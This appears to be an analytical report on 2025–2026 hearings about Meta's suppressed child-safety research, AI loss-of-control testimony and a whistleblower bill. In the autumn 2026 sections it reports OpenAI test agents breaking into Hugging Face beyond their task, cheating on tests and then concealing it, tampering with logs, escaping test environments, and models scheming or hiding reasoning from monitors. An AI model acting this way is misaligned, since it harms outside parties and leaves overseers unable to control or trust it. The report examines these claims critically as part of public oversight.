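Researchers had to delete their raw data within 90 days to protect the people they had studied, so if a lawyer removed a finding from the report, no record of it would remain. Sattizahn testified that Meta's lawyers had told him dozens of times that they did not want certain data because an outside audit would reveal that Meta had known about the harm. Both witnesses said that lawyers had threatened their jobs.

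His most detailed example came from Germany, where Meta had resumed headset sales in 2022. Researchers were interviewing a mother and her son at home when the boy said that strangers in VR had asked his younger brother, who was eight or nine, for sex and nude photographs. Sattizahn said that Meta tried to stop the questioning during the interview and afterwards told the team to delete its notes and recordings.

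Meta's spokeswoman told the press that privacy rules require the company to delete information about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. But Sattizahn testified that the mother was in the room, gave explicit consent and kept asking her son to continue. If he is right, the rules did not require Meta to delete anything, though only Meta's records of the interview could settle this. He said managers never explained why Meta had commissioned the study, but he believed it wanted a paper trail to show that the headsets were safe.

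Savage's main example was Project Horton, a study of VR users' real ages. She said Meta's chief technology officer had approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, and Meta then cancelled it without explanation. She thought only Zuckerberg could have overruled the officer, and that accurate ages would have forced Meta to close a great many accounts. She knew firsthand that the study had been cancelled, but she inferred the reason.

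### How many children, and how much harm

One of the less reliable figures from the hearing was that most VR users are under 13. Savage said that whenever she used VR, most of the people she met sounded younger than 13. A few minutes later, Hawley restated this as a majority of all VR users being under 13, and Savage agreed. Her observations can't support that figure because she met only people in the social spaces she happened to visit. She had also said in her opening statement that Meta would not let her measure how many children were being harmed.

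Sattizahn's surveys are better evidence. In one from January 2023, nearly half of users reported some harm, and one in ten reported severe harm such as racism or sexual misconduct. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, cited another of his results, in which 36 per cent of users reported unwanted sexual advances often or every time. Sattizahn recalled that between 10 and 20 per cent had experienced groping, solicitation or similar abuse, with a much higher share among women, and offered to check. The two figures may measure different things, since not every unwanted advance involves groping, but nobody at the hearing reconciled them.

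Hawley also displayed Zuckerberg's January 2024 testimony that Meta did not allow people under 13 on its service and removed those it found. Sattizahn called this "a lie by avoidance", because Meta took care not to find them. Klobuchar had mentioned in her opening remarks that Meta lowered the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, but no senator connected this to Zuckerberg's testimony. Meta made the change in 2023, for children with parent-managed accounts, so his statement was already wrong when he made it if he meant all of Meta's services. He may have been thinking only of Facebook and Instagram.

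### Meta's denial and the documents

Blumenthal read Meta's response into the record. The company said the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It stood by its research team's "excellent work" and was "dismayed by these mischaracterizations". Sattizahn added that another spokesman, Andy Stone, had pointed to some 180 studies, including work on harm to young people.

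The number of studies is a weak defence, because the witnesses accepted that Meta did research and complained about what its lawyers kept out of it. Meta's point about selection is fairer, since a handful of episodes cannot show how it treated the other studies. The company could have answered both points by publishing drafts of the disputed reports beside the final versions. Blumenthal said he and Blackburn would write to demand the research and Meta's policies on it.

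The documents particularly support the witnesses' charge that Meta avoided learning about young children. Blumenthal read from messages that the *Washington Post* had published the day before. In them, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher to word a question so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13". The researcher said he had not directly asked adults whether their children used the headsets, and the lawyer replied, "Okay. That's great." The messages are less damaging to Meta on the question of deletion. When parents complained in a 2023 survey that a safety tool was not working, the lawyer advised that Meta could not destroy the answers it already had, but could reduce such answers in future.

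In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) thanked five other past and current Meta researchers who had joined the disclosure. Neither he nor Savage mentioned any legal order like the one against Wynn-Williams. Grassley suggested that Meta had retaliated against Sattizahn by dismissing him. Sattizahn had a very good review in March 2023, raised concerns about children's privacy law that October, and lost his job six months later. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it.

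The Senate Judiciary Committee published the printed record, *Hidden Harms* (2026), within about a year. It lists written answers from both witnesses to senators' later questions.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked whether other technology companies treated research this way. "This is pure Meta," Sattizahn replied, basing his answer on his earlier job at Sony and on colleagues who had worked at Google and elsewhere. Google's handling of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper suggests that Meta was not the only company to treat research this way.

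### The chatbot guidelines

The clearest AI safety failure presented at the September hearing came from a document that neither witness had supplied. Hawley displayed a passage from Meta's internal guidelines for its AI chatbots, parts of which Reuters had published in August 2025. Under the guidelines, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed to Reuters that the document was genuine, but said that such passages were mistakes, inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them.

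Both witnesses told Hawley that the guidelines did not surprise them and that they would not trust Meta's promise to do better. These were opinions, since Sattizahn said he had never worked on the chatbot team and Klobuchar noted that both had left before Meta's recent push into generative AI. Sattizahn did have relevant experience with Facebook's ranking algorithms, which decide what people see. When he tried to make them safer by adjusting their variables, the engineers told him they did not look at the variables. The engineers assumed an algorithm was good if it predicted well and people spent more time on the site.

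Two days after the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Meta's own records had already shown that few parents use such controls in VR; Sattizahn put the figure at between 2 and 10 per cent.

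## The hearings of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told lawmakers that developers might lose control of their AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo testified in the Senate on 30 September, and he and two others testified to the New York City Council five days later. Lawmakers had new reason to listen because OpenAI's systems had attacked another company in July, and in September a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction.

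### The breach and the resignation

Chris Painter, president of METR, the nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, told senators about an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could break into computer systems. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in an environment it believed was sealed. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, the company that hosts other developers' models, though this was not part of their task. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test, and they spent days trying to hide the cheating. METR had investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported Painter's testimony.

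On 9 September Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman. He accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and called it "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. He asked 16 questions and wanted answers and documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate queries. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, noted that Hawley also used that week's warnings about the existential risk of AI to support his inquiry.

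Jacob Coxon had started those warnings the day before. He had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and gave up his equity when he resigned. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

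Coxon's post made a claim about what people inside the companies believe, and his colleagues' replies are good evidence that they do believe it, at least at Anthropic. The replies are much weaker evidence that the belief is right. They were also unusual because they came from current employees, who could lose their jobs. No current employee testified in 2024, and several people signed that year's "Right to Warn" letter anonymously.

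Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, but their leaders did not hurry. The House had only four more working days before the November election, and many Democrats spoke of AI as a matter for 2027. A senior Democrat on a committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

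### A private briefing on 16 September

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, arranged the first session, a private briefing for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), an article from the week before, lists three speakers invited for an hour: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who left Google in 2023; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the list.

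A private briefing is not testimony, because the speakers take no oath and the public gets no transcript. Without a public transcript, anything Hinton told the senators about Google, where he worked for about ten years, cannot count as evidence here.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who have both testified to Congress on technology, object to closed sessions in general in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They cite the nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, held in 2023, where technology executives spoke to senators and the press could neither watch nor check what they said. Hickok and Rotenberg think this secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills. That is difficult to establish, and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Sanders's briefing probably did less harm to the public record,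 since the Senate discussed the same breach in public two weeks later.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said that he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined. OpenAI still had a day left to answer the 16 questions. Nobody defended OpenAI at this hearing or at the 2024 hearing, to which the senators had invited no company representative.

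| Witness | Position | Basis of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director, AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit | Former OpenAI researcher; published reports since |
| Chris Painter | President, METR | METR's investigation of the breach |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive and co-founder, Apollo Research | Apollo's tests of models for deception |
| Paul Ohm | Law professor, Georgetown University | Legal expertise |
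| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president, Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm | Attacks on industrial systems |

Of the five, Liu describes only Kokotajlo as a former employee of an AI developer. Painter, an outsider, had the closest knowledge of what OpenAI's agents did. He said that breaking into Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal the agents had pursued. He also said they had tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. In 2024, William Saunders had warned the Senate that a future system might hide its misbehaviour from its developer, as Painter said these agents had tried to do.

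Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several rogue "swarms", his term for groups of agents acting together, and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the text of his spoken statement). He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident and had allowed it only six days on the premises. He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death and refusing to discuss the other dinosaur escapes.

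Painter's account of the July breach may be an incomplete picture of OpenAI's agents because METR's access was limited, though the limits give little reason to doubt the account itself. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was worried that companies might never report many incidents publicly. By the end of September, developers had disclosed 13 escapes from test environments, according to the South Korean article *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언* in OhmyNews: five at OpenAI, four at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta. The companies had volunteered all of these, so one with a low count may have looked less carefully or disclosed less.

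Hobbhahn testified that researchers already see what he called scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing another goal. His company had worked with OpenAI on the 2025 tests for covert behaviour. He asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and measures to keep models' reasoning open to human inspection. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of bad intentions. This works only as long as the text is legible and reflects what the model is doing.

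Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. A year earlier, researchers studying one OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said developers could train other models to translate it, but that this would be brittle, since anyone who could not read the original would have to trust the translation. He said there was no reliable solution.

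Gaudette testified about people who use AI for attacks, a different problem from agents that escape control. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system guided the attacker towards the network that runs the machinery and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. AI made the attempt faster and easier, but the attack used no new technique. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

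### What Kokotajlo could know

Kokotajlo told the senators that forecasting the future of AI had been part of his job at OpenAI. He had resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. Saunders had given much the same reason for leaving in 2024. However, Kokotajlo spoke as an outsider about how OpenAI works now. He had left more than two years before the hearing, and his account of the breach came from public reports.

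Kokotajlo's main evidence from inside OpenAI was a quotation from a statement recently published by Dan Selsam, a prominent researcher there. Selsam wrote that staff were becoming dependent on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he himself barely looked at raw code any more. Kokotajlo's account of this is second-hand, but Selsam was writing under his own name about his own work, so his statement is arguably better evidence of current practice than anything Kokotajlo remembered.

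Most of the statement was a forecast. Kokotajlo expected the companies to automate AI research, and put the chance of this at about 50 per cent by the end of 2028. People would then be like the directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on that staff to explain what it was doing. He said developers would find it harder to notice a model with the wrong goals because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

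The Hugging Face agents are some evidence for this. Kokotajlo said they had apparently gone through some alignment training and had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests. If so, OpenAI's tests did not predict how these agents behaved. That is a reason to doubt a developer who offers good scores as proof of safety, though one failure does not show that the tests are useless.

Kokotajlo's halfway date is nine months later than OpenAI's own target of March 2028, and Hobbhahn told the subcommittee that leading developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. A target is not a forecast, and companies miss targets, but Kokotajlo was more cautious on timing than the company he was criticising. The main disagreement is about whether people would remain in control afterwards.

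He asked Congress for much greater transparency about the industry and for companies to move computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested reducing that to perhaps 10 per cent. The freed computing power would go to products for customers, safety research or lower prices.

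Kokotajlo's second request goes much further than the measures Helen Toner had called light-touch in 2024, and it would be hard to enforce. Someone would have to decide what counts as research towards automation, and a company could relabel the work. OpenAI's promise to spend 20 per cent of its computing on safety had run into the same difficulty. Kokotajlo's test was whether progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic slowed. But much of the data on that progress comes from the companies, so the second request would not work without the first. Anthropic, for example, reported that the share of its AI research led by its own models had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

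### Liability and China

Hawley asked why "If you break it, you pay for it" should not be standard American law for AI. Ohm answered that to some extent it already is. People harmed by an AI system can sometimes sue under state laws on negligence and defective products, and governments can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. But he expected years of confusing court cases and thought a clear statute would be better.

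Criminal law is harder to apply because many offences require proof of intent, and no person may have intended what an agent did. Ohm proposed strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, for AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. His proposal is narrower than Hawley's slogan. The Hugging Face breach caused no reported injury, so Ohm's rule would probably cover it only if the law treated a host of AI models as critical infrastructure.

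A court may settle part of the question first. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach, under the state's computer access law. The group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the incident was serious.

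Senators debated whether American limits on AI would hand China the lead. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted better safeguards but no halt, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gallego doubted this premise and asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue agents loose in an economy it closely controls.

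Gallego's point is a good answer to the idea that China would release uncontrolled agents at home, but it is less convincing about research, because the Chinese government could restrict public use and still let its laboratories race ahead. Saunders had given senators a different answer in 2024, when he pointed out that a developer with poor security may lose its lead to theft. The breach strengthened his case, since OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents cast doubt on its ability to keep intruders out. Kokotajlo's proposal to move computing into other uses also partly addresses Peters's concern, since American companies would keep their computers and could still sell products. But they would give up some research speed, which is what Ernst feared.

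### The New York City Council

On 5 October all 51 members of the New York City Council sat as a single committee for the first time since 2022, to consider AI bills proposed by the speaker, Julie Menin. A city council has far less power over AI developers than Congress, but Menin got former staff and company representatives to speak at the same hearing, which the Senate had not done, so readers can compare what they said.

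Coxon came voluntarily, but the council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). The council rarely subpoenas witnesses. It may have done so here to help willing witnesses, since a former employer will find it harder to accuse someone of breaking a confidentiality promise if the law compelled them to speak. Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely.

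Kokotajlo largely repeated his Senate statement, including a warning that the industry might believe it had solved a problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". His two appearances should therefore count as one piece of evidence. OhmyNews reported that he also said he had seen the companies' race towards superintelligence and their habit of moving fast at OpenAI, and still heard about both from friends there and at Anthropic.

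Coxon was by far the most recent insider, having left Anthropic only a month earlier. He said that "it is more likely than not that humanity loses control" on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that towards the end of his time at Anthropic he had been trying to automate his own job, and that AI was nearly capable of doing it. According to him, AI now wrote most of the code at the labs, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore".

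Anthropic has confirmed the part about the code. In June 2026 it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude model had produced over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. The claim about careless checking matters more for safety, and it rests on what Coxon saw and on Selsam's similar remark about OpenAI. Anthropic could answer it by publishing how much of that code a person reviews and how many faults get past the checks. Coxon was there for only four months, and his account may reflect the part of the company where he worked.

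Turner gave the most detailed first-hand account of the day, though it had little to do with how Google tests its models. He had left Google DeepMind in June after Google signed a Pentagon contract that he opposed, which he said came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". Turner had sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal for contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, "who never finished evaluating it", Turner said. Google signed while they were still considering it.

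Turner's account is unusually easy to check, because he named the people involved and Google should have the documents. He knew firsthand what he sent and what he heard back, but probably knew less about why the executives took so long. They may have been slow or busy, or Google may already have decided. He also had a grievance, and told the council that he had felt "ashamed of Demis and of working at Google". Margaret Mitchell had testified in 2024 that companies leave safety staff out of critical decisions. If Turner is right, Google did the same more than five years after it dismissed her.

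### The companies' answers

*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council that their systems were already improving people's lives and that their companies were focused on safety. SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, sent nobody, according to The Indian Express. A few weeks earlier, Musk had supported a call from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Of the companies whose leaders had backed Amodei, only Musk's was not there for the council to question about the call.

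Menin began by asking each of the four companies to quantify the worst-case risk, and none did. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said, "I don't know." She added that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because no such level was "remotely acceptable".

Others, including the head of one of the four companies, have given numbers.

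| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI | September 2024 | At least 10 per cent | Something catastrophically dangerous within about three years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25 per cent | AI's future going "really, really badly" |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | October 2026 | More than 50 per cent | Humanity losing control of AI, on the current path |
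| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | About one in three | An AI takeover |
| Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI | October 2026 | None given | Catastrophe |

Amodei's figure appears in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The estimates cover different events over different periods, so averaging them would be misleading, and they don't show that the danger has grown from 10 to 50 per cent since 2024. They are also personal judgements, and because no experiment can produce such a number, Dwyer had good reason not to invent one.

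Her second sentence is harder to defend. If a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, a company must have some grounds for thinking its own risk is lower, and a company that doesn't know the risk has none. Dwyer's own standard was that OpenAI should not train models unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Applied strictly, this would be a more demanding promise than anything Altman told the Senate in 2023, because it covers training as well as release and puts the burden of proof on the company. OpenAI would now have to explain what case it had made for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

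Menin also asked about an interview, published the day before, in which Altman had said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Dugan, in the *Wall Street Journal*, called this one of the tenser moments. The companies replied that safety rules mattered and that the risk of catastrophe was not acceptable. Dwyer said OpenAI wanted to get the technology to as many people as possible so that they could benefit. Altman may have meant smaller harms than those Menin had in mind. Dwyer did not say in reply where OpenAI draws the line between the bad things the public should accept and the risks it shouldn't.

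Anthropic's representative, Logan Graham, was in a more awkward position than Dwyer. He told the council that getting AI wrong would have real consequences and that Anthropic had to "work relentlessly" to reduce the risks, and he welcomed "smart regulation". None of this contradicts Coxon, and Anthropic agrees with much of the warning. Amodei's estimate of the chance of disaster is not far below Turner's. Anthropic and its former employee disagree mainly about whether the company should keep building such systems in the meantime.

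The representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said they supported safeguards, including outside evaluators. Dugan does not list Google among these companies, though Hassabis has called for an international body to set safety standards. Asked about researchers OpenAI had reportedly fired for sharing information on rogue agents, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know the reason.

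Dugan does not say whether the company panel spoke under oath. This makes little difference to the value of their evidence, since most of what they said described intentions or admitted ignorance, which would be hard to prove false. Questions about facts would have been more useful, but nobody is reported to have asked the companies how many incidents they had not disclosed, or how much AI-written code their staff review.

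### More forecast than in 2024

The 2024 witnesses also made predictions, but their most useful testimony was about events inside the companies. Saunders described engineers who could have stolen GPT-4, and Toner described a release that had bypassed the safety board. Reporters and senators could follow up on such accounts, and later evidence supported several of them.

The former staff who testified in 2026 talked much more about what might happen. The main exceptions were Coxon on code review and Turner on the Pentagon contract. Kokotajlo had been away from OpenAI for too long to offer much else, and Coxon had been at Anthropic too briefly. Their forecasts are worth hearing because they have worked on the technology and some of the 2024 warnings have come partly true. But senators can check claims about an exit agreement or a launch schedule by demanding the documents, and they can't check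 a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of losing control that way.

Hard evidence about the companies increased, but it came mainly from outsiders. Painter's account of the breach was more specific than almost anything in the 2024 hearing, and he could give it because OpenAI had given METR access. Relying on such access is also a weakness, since a company that can refuse it controls what the witness learns. Employees can see what goes wrong without being granted access, although Coxon's and Turner's accounts show how little of a company one person sees.

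### From October to December

The Senate appears to have held no further hearings with former staff of the AI developers by early December 2026. The most prominent witness after the autumn hearings was Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whom the Senate Banking Committee questioned on 3 December at a hearing on the possible transfer of advanced chips to China.

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas were a stronger tool than the letter in which Hawley had asked OpenAI for its documents. If the agency publishes what it gets, outsiders may be able to check some of what Kokotajlo said about the incidents METR could not investigate.

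Kokotajlo had also told senators that the companies talked about slowing down but had not meaningfully done so. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a concrete and voluntary step, but whether it counts as a meaningful slowdown depends on how Anthropic uses its computing power during those weeks, because work on automating research could continue without the new model.

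More hearings are likely in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November election and will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, plans hearings on AI safety after government testers got four leading chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks, according to *US senator readies AI safety hearings* in Tom's Guide. A committee could subpoena an executive such as Altman and question former staff at the same hearing.

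## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

At a Senate hearing in 2024, Helen Toner, William Saunders and Margaret Mitchell asked senators to protect people who report safety problems at AI companies. Eight months later, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would do most of what they asked. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

### The gap the witnesses described

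*Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Luskin, 2024) transcribes the exchange in which Senator Blumenthal asked the panel about whistleblowing. Saunders said that employees want to know who they can talk to and what legal protection they have. He said that the contact should understand the technical problem and have some power to act on it, and that the protection should cover suspected harm or risk to society as well as suspected breaches of the law.

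Toner explained that ordinary whistleblower protection falls short because few laws regulate AI development. A company can do something alarming without breaking any of them, which leaves it unclear whether whistleblower law applies. An employee has to guess, for example, whether a safety problem is enough of a financial matter to interest the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Blumenthal agreed that a company can leave safety features out of a product without doing anything illegal, however harmful the result.

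There is no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Private employees depend on separate statutes for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. New York's law is an exception, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California.

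### What the bill covers

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid an employer to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against someone for lawfully reporting either of two things:

- **An AI security vulnerability:** a failure or lapse in security that could allow someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Technology is emerging if its performance, complexity or autonomy is comparable to the state of the art at the time, or better.
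- **An AI violation:** either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The clause on danger closes most of the gap Toner described, since a company can ignore a danger without breaking a law. It borrows its standard from the law for federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read that standard as requiring a catastrophe. A whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong, and Luskin stresses in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that nobody has to prove a law was broken.

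The bill's text refers to a company's failure to respond to a danger, which is slightly narrower than the protection for disclosing a danger that Sayidali and colleagues describe. When an employee notices a danger and tells a manager straight away, the company has not yet failed to respond. A court might well protect that employee anyway, but Congress could remove the doubt with a few words.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to nearly any business that pays people for work, so it would protect a nurse at a hospital that uses AI as well as a researcher at OpenAI. It leaves out everyday products that contain AI, such as word processors and map software. Toner might not have qualified, because a company director is not usually an employee or a contractor.

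### Where a report may go

The bill protects employees who report a problem to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects employees who report it inside the company, to a supervisor or to anyone who seems to have the authority to investigate or stop it. The same protection covers people who testify about such matters in a congressional investigation, as Saunders did.

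The Act does not protect reports to journalists, the public or independent safety researchers, although the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted staff to be able to go public as a last resort.

The bill does not give Saunders the clear point of contact he wanted. One of the permitted recipients is "the appropriate regulatory official", but no federal agency has general responsibility for AI safety, so employees would have to work out who that is. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* comes closer. It describes a voluntary programme, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run, for reporting and tracking flaws in AI systems. But NIST sets standards and is not a regulator, so Grassley's bill might not protect an employee who reported a flaw there. Congress would need to add NIST to the list of recipients for the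 two bills to work together.

### Complaints, remedies and contracts

An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the rules Congress wrote for airline workers who report safety problems. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court and have a jury decide.

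Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year time limit, but in the text of Grassley's bill that limit applies to the lawsuit. The airline rules give a person only 90 days to complain to the Secretary, and the bill sets no other deadline for that step. Since nobody can sue without complaining first, most employees would probably have to act within those 90 days.

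An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for a year would receive $600,000 in pay, plus interest. Staff such as Daniel Kokotajlo can have far more at stake in equity than in salary. The bill also forbids discrimination after employment ends, so a company that took back a former employee's equity because of a report to Congress would probably violate it.

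No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force an employee into arbitration first. These limits address a reason given for the bill in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government.

Under the clause, a company could still enforce such an agreement against a former employee who spoke to a newspaper or wrote a book. Meta could probably still have stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir, but it would have had much more difficulty using the same agreement to keep her from telling Congress about an AI security risk.

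### An engineer who finds weak access controls

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had discovered in 2023 that hundreds of staff could bypass the access controls and copy GPT-4, as Saunders later told the Senate. Under the Act, this flaw would be an AI security vulnerability because GPT-4 was then among the most capable models in the world. The engineer would not have to show that anyone had stolen the model, that OpenAI had broken a law, or that a stolen copy would be dangerous.

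If an OpenAI employee reported a safety concern to her manager and, when nothing changed, wrote to a senator, the Act would protect her at both steps. If OpenAI dismissed her a week later and said it had already planned to cut her job, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor and point to the timing, which is often enough to get such a case started. OpenAI would then need strong evidence of its earlier plan, such as a dated list of the jobs it meant to cut.

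Small changes to the story would weaken her case. If she had sent the same details to a newspaper, the Act would not have protected her. If she had reported the flaw in 2026 and it exposed only GPT-4, it would not have counted as a security vulnerability, because GPT-4 would no longer have been state of the art. She would have had to argue instead that OpenAI was ignoring a substantial and specific danger, which is hard to show for a model that free, downloadable ones now outperform.

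The Act fits Saunders's complaint about security much better than his complaint about the Superalignment team. OpenAI's promise of computing power was voluntary, so breaking it would probably not violate federal law. The team also worked on dangers from systems that nobody had built yet. When courts apply the standard to federal employees, they consider how likely the harm is and how soon it may come, and a researcher worried about superintelligence in 2023 would have struggled on both points.

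It is less clear whether the Act would have protected a report about the rushed testing of GPT-4o. An employee could have argued that skipping proper tests was itself a failure to respond to danger, but even staff who were unhappy with the testing had expected the model to pass.

### The researchers OpenAI fired

On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside AI safety group Redwood Research.

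According to the letter, OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never shared the company's confidential information with outsiders. Both accounts could be sincere if OpenAI's rules cover more than the researchers regard as confidential. The disappearing messages prove little, since people use them for many reasons, but they make it hard for either side to show what the researchers told Greenblatt.

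The Act would probably not have protected these conversations, even if the researchers had been warning Greenblatt about a serious danger. He was neither a government official nor their superior, so the bill does not cover reports to him. The researchers would have a claim only if they had also raised concerns inside OpenAI or with the government, and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them over the chats alone.

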